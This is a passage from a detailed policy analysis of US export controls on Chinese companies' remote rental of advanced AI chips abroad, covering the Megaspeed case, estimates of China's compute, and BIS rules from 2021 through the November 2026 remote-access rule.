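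More than a year passed before BIS restricted exports to the company. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly that the Commerce Department was late to act. By then the case had become a scandal, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his ties to Alice Huang, who is not a relative. He returned 11 days later. On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List, according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred.

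On 8 December, federal prosecutors charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, with conspiring to violate export controls. They allege that he financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged the servers' shipment to China. Shao's alleged partners include a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, who has pleaded not guilty. According to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), the alleged scheme involved more than $2.5 billion of servers, though it is unclear how many of them passed through Megaspeed. Shao is a fugitive, and prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed.

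Singapore is investigating possible breaches of its own laws. Its police looked into suspected false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role, and the government has barred her from returning. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said, "We do not enforce America's export controls," but added that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get around them.

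Megaspeed denies smuggling chips and says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It also says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and promised to "seek all legal avenues" against it (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*).

Nvidia's account of chip diversion has changed. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He still told Congress that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed.

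### How much computing power do they rent?

Nobody has a reliable count of China's computing power. The most detailed public estimate is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the spring of 2026. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. This method ignores memory and software, so it undervalues some chips that are slow at arithmetic but good at running trained models.

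| Source of China's computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Chinese companies rent roughly as much computing power as China's own chip industry has supplied. The central estimate for rented computing power is slightly higher, but the ranges overlap so much that it could easily be the smaller of the two. Renting adds about 50% to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China.

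ChinaTalk's analyst estimated the rental figure by simulation. He gave each known or reported overseas project a range of possible sizes, added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and multiplied the result to account for undiscovered rentals. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. The multiplier is a guess, and the largest uncertainty comes from a single cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. The smuggling estimates are just as uncertain. News of the Super Micro case raised the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

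A second ChinaTalk writer also arrived at about 2.8 million in total by starting from the needs of China's AI models, but described that method as less precise and warned that the errors might have cancelled out. A reader pointed to a Chinese official's statement that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, as is common in such figures, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. Neither check provides much evidence about rentals alone.

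*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates lower and upper bounds instead. The lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is the sum of the rentals that journalists had reported. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted those that belong to companies without cloud businesses, went to China or serve America's leading AI developers. That left about 9 million for anyone to rent. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound if the press reports are accurate. Since that bound counts only deals that reporters found, ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million seems the better guess.

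Both estimates include some chips in the United States, so they do not measure overseas rental alone. Distance should not matter much for large training runs, because the chips exchange data constantly with one another inside one building, and the developer in Beijing only needs to send instructions and check progress. A reader made this point in response to ChinaTalk, which doubts that distant chips are much use for such runs because of latency, the delay as signals travel. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than latency.

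Rental also gives Chinese companies access to better hardware than they can get at home. King notes that BIS reportedly limits each Chinese customer to 75,000 H200s and does not allow sales of Blackwell chips, while rentals had no such cap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, which runs on Huawei's chips. They estimated its computing power at roughly 7 per cent of that of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

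The rented share may grow. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the South China Morning Post reported a forecast that remote access would give Chinese companies the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, up from 1 million in 2026. That report appeared in October 2026, a few weeks before BIS began requiring licences for large overseas data centres with Chinese customers.

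### The case for allowing rentals

Until November 2026 such rentals were mostly lawful, and American companies profited from them. Nvidia and its server makers earn as much from a chip in Johor as from one in Texas, and American cloud companies have put more than $21 billion into AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tan. Supporters also argue that renting keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, and that a ban would push them towards Huawei. Critics reply that these developers use the chips to compete with American AI companies, and that those companies have far more at stake than the rental income is worth.

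Another argument is that the United States can monitor and cut off access to a rented chip more easily than a sold one. It can press a provider in Malaysia to drop a customer, but it has no way to switch off an H100 in Shanghai. American law also lets intelligence agencies collect information on foreigners from US cloud companies. Tan suggests that this might show the government what Chinese developers are building, and that it may have held back from restricting rentals partly to keep getting this information.

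In practice, Washington seems to see little of what Chinese companies do with rented chips. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run. When ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, none would answer. Indosat, Aolani and Megaspeed are not American companies. Tan thinks Chinese customers probably prefer data centres in third countries because Washington can gather less intelligence there.

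## What did regulators try before November 2026?

The executive branch tried to regulate chip rentals in three ways without a new statute. It proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report large training runs, it attached conditions to chip shipments, and it warned companies that some rentals might already need a licence. Chinese companies could still rent chips for ordinary commercial work throughout this period.

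### Identifying customers under emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) suits cloud computing better than ECRA in one respect, because it can cover a rental even though no item moves. Once a president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, IEEPA lets the government regulate transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the Treasury has long treated contracts and services as property when it imposes sanctions under the Act. But each measure must deal with the declared emergency.

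The emergency in this case was that foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could trace them. In January 2021 President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the department to also make providers report foreigners who use their services to train large AI models that could help with such attacks.

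BIS combined the two orders in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Each American provider would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25 per cent of it. Providers would have had to require the same checks from their foreign resellers. Some of the Chinese public bodies in Reuters's tender documents reached Amazon's cloud through resellers, a route the rule would have covered.

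Under a separate duty for AI, a provider that knew a foreign customer's deal could result in the training of a large model with hacking potential would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have named the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run and the type of chip. BIS used almost the same definition of knowledge as the EAR, so awareness of a high probability would have counted as knowledge. The provider would not have needed permission to let the training go ahead.

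BIS left the definition of a large model to later rules, but Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Few models of the time came near it. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token, or fragment of text, that the model processes. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

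That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 in Virginia without anyone having to report it.

The proposal would have let BIS tell American providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for customers from a whole country. BIS would first have had to find that those customers were using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or supplying them to people who did. Evidence that a company was training a powerful model, even for an army, would not have been enough by itself.

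These duties would have covered American companies renting out chips inside the United States, where ECRA is weakest, but not the Singaporean company with servers in Malaysia. BIS also excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Industry commenters had argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. The duties might not have applied to the cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor if a foreign subsidiary supplied the service.

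Companies had raised other objections in 2021, when BIS asked for comments on how to carry out the first order. They warned that identity checks would be expensive, that competent hackers would get past them, and that customers would move to foreign providers. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, written after the 2024 proposal, Slack, Duffy and colleagues compared the checks with those banks must perform. They also pointed out that BIS had defined IaaS broadly enough to include services that help deliver web pages or look up internet addresses, which have little to do with training AI.

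BIS estimated that checking one new account would cost about $39, and that the whole industry would spend between $77,880 and $71.5 million a year. The lower figure assumes 20 providers, each opening 100 accounts a year that need a check, which is implausible for an industry that includes Amazon and Microsoft. The upper figure is also implausible because it counts every American telecoms reseller as a cloud provider.

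The comment period closed in April 2024, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order after returning to office in January 2025. This removed the legal basis for the training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers. He left his own 2021 order in place, so BIS could still finalize the requirement for identity checks on direct customers.

### Approving data centres one at a time

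BIS's second approach was to use its controls on hardware. If a chip needs a licence, BIS can set terms for its later use, including who may use it remotely. In October 2024 it did this for data centres by expanding its validated end-user programme. BIS vets a foreign company once under this programme, and suppliers can then ship to it without individual licences. The original programme dates from 2007 and serves companies in China and India, according to Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024).

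The new version was for data centres in countries where advanced chips needed a licence, such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, but not for those in D:5 countries. Under BIS's October 2024 rule, an applicant normally had to list its current and potential customers and explain how much computing power each use required. It also had to accept inspections by American officials, and its government had to give assurances about safe use of the technology. BIS would then set conditions to suit the risk. One example it gave was a promise not to supply computing power above set thresholds to "entities or countries of concern".

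A condition like that would have controlled rentals directly, but it bound only companies that applied to the programme, and a company had a reason to apply only if its chips needed a licence. In 2024 a non-Chinese buyer in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia generally did not need one, so the data centres that Chinese customers were using had no reason to apply. According to Nixon Peabody, BIS had not publicly approved any data centres when the programme took effect.

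### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS announced a far more ambitious rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to send the most capable chips anywhere in the world. A shipment to Malaysia would therefore have needed BIS's approval, and BIS could have attached terms to it. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from an archive of AI laws and policies, divides the world into three groups:

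- **The United States and 18 partners**, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. Companies based in these places could receive chips there without a licence, after making certain promises.
- **Macau and the D:5 countries**, including China. BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence.
- **Everywhere else**, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Malaysia. BIS would usually grant licences until the country had used up a fixed allocation, and refuse them after that.

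The allocation was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s. BIS could double it for a country whose government gave suitable assurances. Companies could also apply for approval as data-centre operators. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that approved operators' chips would not count against the country's allocation.

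Operators could get two kinds of approval. A "universal" operator had to be based in the first group and could build in any country outside Macau and D:5. It could keep no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the first group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A "national" operator could be based in any country outside Macau and D:5, but needed separate approval for each country where it built.

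| Limit under the Diffusion Rule | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Standard country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country allocation with full government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National operator in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

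BIS worried that chips would leave the country it had approved. Applicants for national approval had to explain how they would prove that the chips were still there, and BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that a chip is close to the server.

Under the rule, approved operators also needed BIS's permission to rent chips to companies based outside the first group for training advanced closed models. These were, roughly, models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train and that their developers had not published. The restriction covered Indian and Brazilian customers as well as Chinese ones. Companies in the first group that received chips without a licence had to promise to follow the same restriction. The rule separately controlled the export of the finished models.

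These terms also applied to an approved operator's parent and subsidiaries, and AGORA's text does not limit them to chips abroad. An American cloud company that wanted universal approval would therefore apparently have had to refuse such customers in the United States too. This condition on exporting chips would have given BIS some control over domestic rentals, but only those by companies that chose to apply.

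Operators also had to prevent anyone from using their chips to support Chinese military or intelligence bodies, whatever the size of the job. But they could let any other customer run finished models on rented chips or use a model through an online interface. BIS said it would restrict those services only if the United States placed equivalent restrictions on chips at home. A customer could also adapt an existing advanced model if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used to train the original.

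ByteDance's later plan for Malaysia shows how these terms might have worked. The cluster would have the computing power of about 90,000 H100s, nearly twice Malaysia's standard allocation, so Aolani Cloud would probably have needed approval as a national operator. Approval required an arrangement between the two governments and regular reports to BIS on Aolani's customers. If Aolani had been approved, ByteDance could still have used the chips to run its models or train smaller ones. But the cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month at 40 per cent of full speed, so the limit on training would have constrained ByteDance.

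Smaller clusters would have been easier to hide from regulators, or would have fallen outside the rule. A company could receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence if neither it nor its parent was based in Macau or a D:5 country. Unlike the approved operators, it did not have to promise anything specific about renting them out. Two years of such orders would have provided more computing power than the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. The rule also placed no new conditions on chips that were already in data centres abroad, unless their owners moved or transferred them.

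### Why BIS abandoned the rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, BIS said it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Kessler told his staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and American allies as the background to the decision. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

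The complaint about allies was fair. The rule would have rationed chips for Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, to control where computing power went in the rest of the world. It would also have given companies in those countries a reason to look for other suppliers. But BIS could have dropped the allocations and kept the limit on renting chips for advanced training, provided that it still required a licence for exports to places like Malaysia. Without that requirement, it would have had nothing to attach the limit to there.

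Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised to publish a formal notice and later a replacement for the AI diffusion rule. Exporters waited 18 months for the formal repeal. During that time the rule stayed in the regulations, but BIS had said it would not enforce it, so companies could not be sure which parts still mattered. In August 2026 the conditions for data-centre operators still appeared in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an online copy of the federal regulations. BIS later confirmed that it had never enforced any part of the rule.

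### A warning about the existing rules

On the day it gave up the Diffusion Rule, BIS published a two-page policy statement on chips used to train AI models. BIS (2025) called it an update to "previous advisory opinions" without saying which ones. The obvious candidates are the letters in which it had told cloud providers that supplying computing capacity was outside the EAR. BIS now said that three activities might need a licence:

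1. Someone ships advanced chips to a cloud provider or another party, knowing that the recipient will use them to train models for a company based in Macau or a D:5 country.
2. Someone makes an in-country transfer of chips that a provider already has, knowing that the new user will train models for such a company.
3. A US person provides support or performs a service, knowing that it may assist such training.

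BIS limited this control to cases where the company also knows that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, which excludes most Chinese rentals. Under the EAR, the weapons uses concern nuclear explosives, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and some other rockets and drones. Military intelligence means the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces. A model that designs a nerve agent would meet this condition, and so would one that analyses satellite images for China's military intelligence service. One that plans the army's supply routes probably would not, and an ordinary commercial chatbot clearly would not.

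BIS kept the condition narrow because it was applying existing rules. For services by US persons, ECRA's closed list would have prevented it from going much further anyway. It could have gone further on shipments and in-country transfers of chips, but only by writing a new regulation.

The second activity matters most for the legal argument about rentals, because BIS now accepted that chips might undergo an in-country transfer while they stayed with a cloud provider. But the wording fits ordinary rentals poorly. BIS described a new user who trains models "for or on behalf of" a Chinese company, but a company that rents raw computing power usually trains its own model. BIS probably meant to include ordinary rentals, but a provider facing a penalty could argue that BIS had not said so.

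Law firms disagreed about how much the statement changed. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* noted that the guidance documents BIS issued that day were not official rules, but predicted that BIS would scrutinise every deal involving advanced chips. Mondaq's *US export controls on AI diffusion officially paused* argued that the guidance gave exporters the "knowledge" that triggers a licence requirement. That seems too strong as a general claim, because BIS said only that Chinese access to chips for training "has the potential" to help with weapons or military intelligence, not that such use is highly probable.

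The statement could still matter if, for example, a provider learned that its customer shared an address with a military research institute. After May 2025 the provider could hardly say it had never considered military uses of AI, and BIS warned companies not to blind themselves to avoid a licence requirement. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes separate guidance from the same day, in which BIS listed warning signs and recommended checks on customers. But a provider that looked into an ordinary Chinese technology company and found no military connection had no duty to apply for a licence, report the rental or limit its size.

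BIS also warned that it might put foreign parties on the Entity List for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". This threat did not depend on anyone's knowledge. It was probably a bigger worry than a fine for a data-centre company outside the United States, because a listing could cut off its supply of chips. But listings target individual companies, and BIS did not list Megaspeed until November 2026.

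The statement covered only training, so it left out Chinese companies that rented chips to run finished models. It also had little effect on providers that did not know what their customers were doing. The large commercial deals continued. Tencent agreed to its rental in Japan seven months after BIS issued the statement, and ByteDance's plan for Malaysia became public three months after that.

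## What does the November 2026 rule on remote access do?

On 19 November 2026 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips that foreign data centres will use to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is 132 pages long and amends ten parts of the federal regulations, but the control on rentals is in a single new section of the EAR, 744.24. The rental itself still needs no licence. BIS instead requires one when someone ships the chips to the data centre or puts them to a new use there.

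### Who needs a licence

Section 744.24 is an end-use control. It applies to anyone who exports or reexports an advanced chip, or transfers one within a foreign country, while knowing that a data centre will use it to provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a D:5 country. The control depends on where the customer is headquartered, so the data centre itself can be in Malaysia, Japan or Norway. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes the control as covering data centres in the embargoed countries themselves.

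The control covers the chips in 3A090, the computers in 4A090, the matching ".z" products, and related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package alongside AI chips.

A seller needs a licence only if it has knowledge of the Chinese customer at the time of the sale. But the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. The control also covers indirect access. If a developer in Beijing rents from a reseller in Singapore, which rents from a data centre in Malaysia, the rule still treats the developer as the relevant customer.

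The headquarters test has some odd results. The control doesn't cover a Chinese-founded developer that moves its headquarters and parent company to Singapore, even if most of its engineers stay in Beijing, but it does cover a French company that a Chinese group buys.

BIS also removed the de minimis exception for this control, so a covered American chip stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign-made system. This probably changes little for AI servers, because the exception's usual limit is 25 per cent of the price and the chips usually account for far more. It matters more for large systems in which the chips are a small part of the price.

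BIS will review licence applications case by case rather than presume denial. This seems lenient for a rule that BIS says will "undermine the ability" of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. A Chinese company that wants to own Blackwell chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, but a Malaysian operator that wants to rent the same chips to that company does not. Case-by-case review lets BIS attach conditions to the rentals it allows, such as limits on quantity or checks on use. The strictness of the control will therefore depend on the licences BIS grants.

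### How much computing power is "significant"?

BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

$$12{,}000{,}000 \div 15{,}800 \approx 760$$

The control begins at about 760 H100s, or 95 ordinary servers with eight chips each. The number is the same for the H200, which has more memory but does arithmetic at the same speed. A Blackwell chip rated at 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 40,000, so 300 of them, or slightly more than four racks of 72, reach the threshold.

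To see what a cluster of this size could train, divide the threshold by 16. This gives the cluster's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, whatever chips it contains: 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a realistic rate for a well-run training job, 90 days of work comes to

$$7.5 \times 10^{17} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{24}$$

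operations. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the cluster would complete some 70 per cent of that training run in 90 days and all of it in a little over four months. DeepSeek's own figure of about 2.8 million chip-hours, on H800s, implies closer to five months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power, without anyone applying for a licence, to reproduce one of the best open models of 2024. It could not get near the largest models of 2026. Llama 3.1 405B would take the same cluster four years, and 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order and the Diffusion Rule, would take more than ten.

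The threshold also applies to running finished models, which BIS had left out of its May 2025 statement. In early 2025 DeepSeek said it needed about 227 servers on average, each with eight H800s, to serve V3 and its reasoning model R1. That is roughly 1,800 chips, or 2.4 times the threshold. A Chinese company could serve a modest number of foreign customers with a smaller rental, but a company as popular as DeepSeek would need a licence or several data centres.

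The large rentals that journalists have uncovered are all far above the threshold:

| Reported arrangement | Computing power | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell chips | 92 million | 8 |
| Tencent in Japan | 15,000 B200s | 600 million | 50 |
| Alibaba's extra capacity from Megaspeed | 44,820 petaflops | 717 million | 60 |
| ByteDance's plan for Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 1.44 billion | 120 |

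TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how fast a customer can compute but not for how long. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for five years does not. BIS could have counted total operations instead, as it proposed in 2024 for the training reports, but speed is much easier to check. An operator knows how many chips it has assigned to a customer even if it cannot see what the chips are doing. The drawback is that a cluster just under the threshold could perform the equivalent of nearly three V3 training runs in a year.

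Splitting a large order among several data centres could get around the limit, so BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That should cover a provider that spreads one training job over three of its own buildings. Whether it would cover a customer that rents from three unrelated providers and connects the sites itself is less clear. Such a customer could use training methods in which distant clusters work separately and exchange results only occasionally. Running finished models is even easier to divide, because each server can answer its own users.

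Splitting would not replace the rentals Chinese companies have now, though. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that they rent the equivalent of about a million H100s. Dividing that into slices of 760 would take some 1,350 unconnected data centres. Malaysia had 55 data centres operating in November, which at one slice each would provide about 42,000 H100s, or 4 per cent of the total.

That calculation assumes that BIS adds up the computing power of all the Chinese customers in a data centre. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If BIS counted each customer separately, twenty unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s in the same building. Morrison Foerster appears to assume the stricter reading, since it suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers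 from the rest. The firm also expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be major subjects of comment.

### Retailers, social media and the recommender exemption

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption benefits Chinese retailers and social media companies that want to serve foreign users from nearby data centres, as well as their American suppliers.

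The same chips can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night. An operator that provides only raw computing power usually cannot tell the difference, so it must rely on what the customer tells it. ByteDance, for example, has one of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops some of China's leading AI models, so it could plausibly give either reason for wanting 36,000 chips in Malaysia. A licence for the whole cluster would let BIS set terms for both uses, whereas an exemption for part of it gives the customer a reason to overstate the size of that part.

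There may also be no clear technical distinction between recommenders and language models. Companies increasingly build recommenders on the same kind of network as language models, and a large recommender can need thousands of chips to train. BIS could reduce the problem by requiring records of how exempt chips are used, or by exempting only systems that the customer already runs for the public.

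### How BIS licenses the chip instead of the rental

ECRA gives BIS no general power over a foreign company's services, so BIS had to regulate the rental through its control over the chip. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's old exemption for cloud computing without entirely overturning it. The 2009 letter still describes the law below the threshold. Above it, the payment, the login and the files that pass between Beijing and Malaysia are no more restricted than before, but the operator may lack permission to use the chips for that customer.

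The strength of this approach depends on when the customer arrives. Suppose again that a Singaporean company wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a developer in Beijing. Together, the chips total 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold.

If the company orders the chips for that purpose after 19 November, BIS can restrict their reexport from Taiwan to Malaysia because of how they will be used after they arrive. BIS can do this even though the developer never physically handles the chips.

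If the company already has the chips and has been renting them to a Korean film studio, BIS relies on ECRA's third kind of movement, the in-country transfer. The rule requires a licence when a data centre "starts providing" significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies after the original export. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must apply. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale.

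### Is taking on a Chinese customer an in-country transfer?

BIS based the requirement on a change of end use, so it does not have to argue that a developer in Beijing is a new end user within Malaysia. The rule treats large-scale service to Chinese companies as an end use, and that use takes place in the Malaysian building.

An operator can still argue that renting out chips is the same use whoever pays. BIS has effectively made the customer's identity part of the definition of the use, which seems to leave little of the statute's distinction between uses and users. But end-use controls have long depended on who benefits. Under the EAR, fitting an engine to a bus and fitting it to an army truck are different uses largely because of whose vehicle it is. ECRA also leaves it to the Secretary to identify the end uses that threaten national security. When a whole cluster passes from a film studio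 to an AI developer, BIS probably has the stronger argument.

Other cases fit less well:

- **A customer grows.** A Beijing company has 700 H100s and asks for 100 more. It is unclear whether the operator then transfers only the last 100 or all 800, although the first 700 are doing just what they did before.
- **A customer changes owners.** A Chinese group buys the Korean studio. The chips, the contract and the work stay the same, but the data centre now serves a company with a Chinese parent. Someone must apply for a licence to make a transfer that happened in a share register in Seoul.
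- **Software assigns the chips.** In a shared pool, a scheduling program moves jobs between machines from minute to minute, so Chinese customers might exceed the threshold on Monday morning and fall below it by lunch.

The change of ownership is the hardest case to defend as a transfer, because nobody has done anything to the chips. A court could reject the rule's application in that case and still uphold it for a new contract. BIS could avoid most of these disputes by attaching the same terms to the original shipment, as it now can for many data centres in Southeast Asia.

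### Existing rentals and past deployments

If the Beijing developer was already using the chips when BIS published the rule, the chips don't move and nothing about their use changes. BIS nevertheless gave operators with such customers 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by that date is not enough.

Under the rule, an operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", but it will not automatically have broken the law. BIS therefore does not need to find a new transfer, because it can refuse to let the operator have more chips whether or not its existing service is lawful. That threat could be worse than a fine for an operator that plans to buy every new generation of Nvidia's hardware, but it is much weaker for one that has already installed all its chips and signed a seven-year contract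 to rent them out.

Morrison Foerster says that the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access. BIS writes in the introduction that a licence is already necessary to move advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, which suggests how the government might argue that some of these arrangements were already unlawful. On a broad reading, "for" could cover more than "to" and include chips that a Singaporean company bought for Alibaba's use, even though Alibaba never received them.

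This reading is doubtful as a general rule. BIS's letters from 2009 and 2014 are evidence against it, and Wiley Rein states that US export controls did not bar this kind of access before November. BIS also limited its May 2025 warning to models for weapons or military intelligence, which would have been pointless if every large Chinese rental already needed a licence. The 90-day period also makes more sense as time to adapt to a new duty than as permission to continue an existing offence.

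The government has a better case against some arrangements. Alibaba's deposits with Megaspeed appear to have covered the full price of some of the hardware. If a Chinese company pays for a cluster in advance, has exclusive use of it for most of its working life and can direct what happens to it, the operator looks more like a custodian than a cloud provider. A prosecutor could then argue that the original shipment was really to the Chinese company, regardless of the contract's wording. That argument would depend on the facts of the deal, and it would not make an ordinary three-month rental unlawful.

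The dispute matters even to companies that BIS never fines. The EAR prohibit people from selling, financing, servicing or using an item if they know someone has violated the rules in connection with it. If a past deployment was illegal, a bank that refinances the data centre or an engineer who repairs its servers could also be at risk. An operator applying for a licence before February therefore has to consider what it is admitting about how it got its chips.

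### Five more countries

Under the rule's other main control, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only the requirement for the five countries, so an American cloud company that uses chips in Malaysia to serve Chinese customers above the threshold still needs a licence under section 744.24.

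| New chips for | Customer | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Singaporean company in Malaysia | A Korean studio | Yes | No |
| A Singaporean company in Malaysia | A Beijing developer | Yes | Yes |
| An American company in Malaysia | A Korean studio | No, with reports | No |
| An American company in Malaysia | A Beijing developer | No, with reports | Yes |
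| A Japanese company in Japan | A Beijing developer | No | Yes |

*The last column assumes computing power above the threshold.*

Under the new rule, BIS will learn of almost every new AI data centre in these countries before the chips arrive, and it can attach conditions on remote use to the licences. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, which would have let BIS do this worldwide, the new rule sets no national allocations and does not cover Poland or Portugal.

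Operators could respond by building elsewhere, such as in the Philippines. Section 744.24 would still apply there, but BIS would depend on sellers and operators to recognise that it did. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage in the five countries, since a local competitor must wait for a licence to buy the same chips. That advantage may be deliberate, because BIS can supervise Microsoft or Oracle much more easily than a two-year-old company in Johor.

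Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for not explaining, country by country, its evidence for choosing these five. It also questions how much diversion new licences would prevent beyond what better enforcement of the old rules would. The first criticism is partly fair for Brazil, which public reports of rented or smuggled chips rarely mention. For Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, there is plenty of evidence of large rentals to Chinese companies, though less of chips being physically moved to China.

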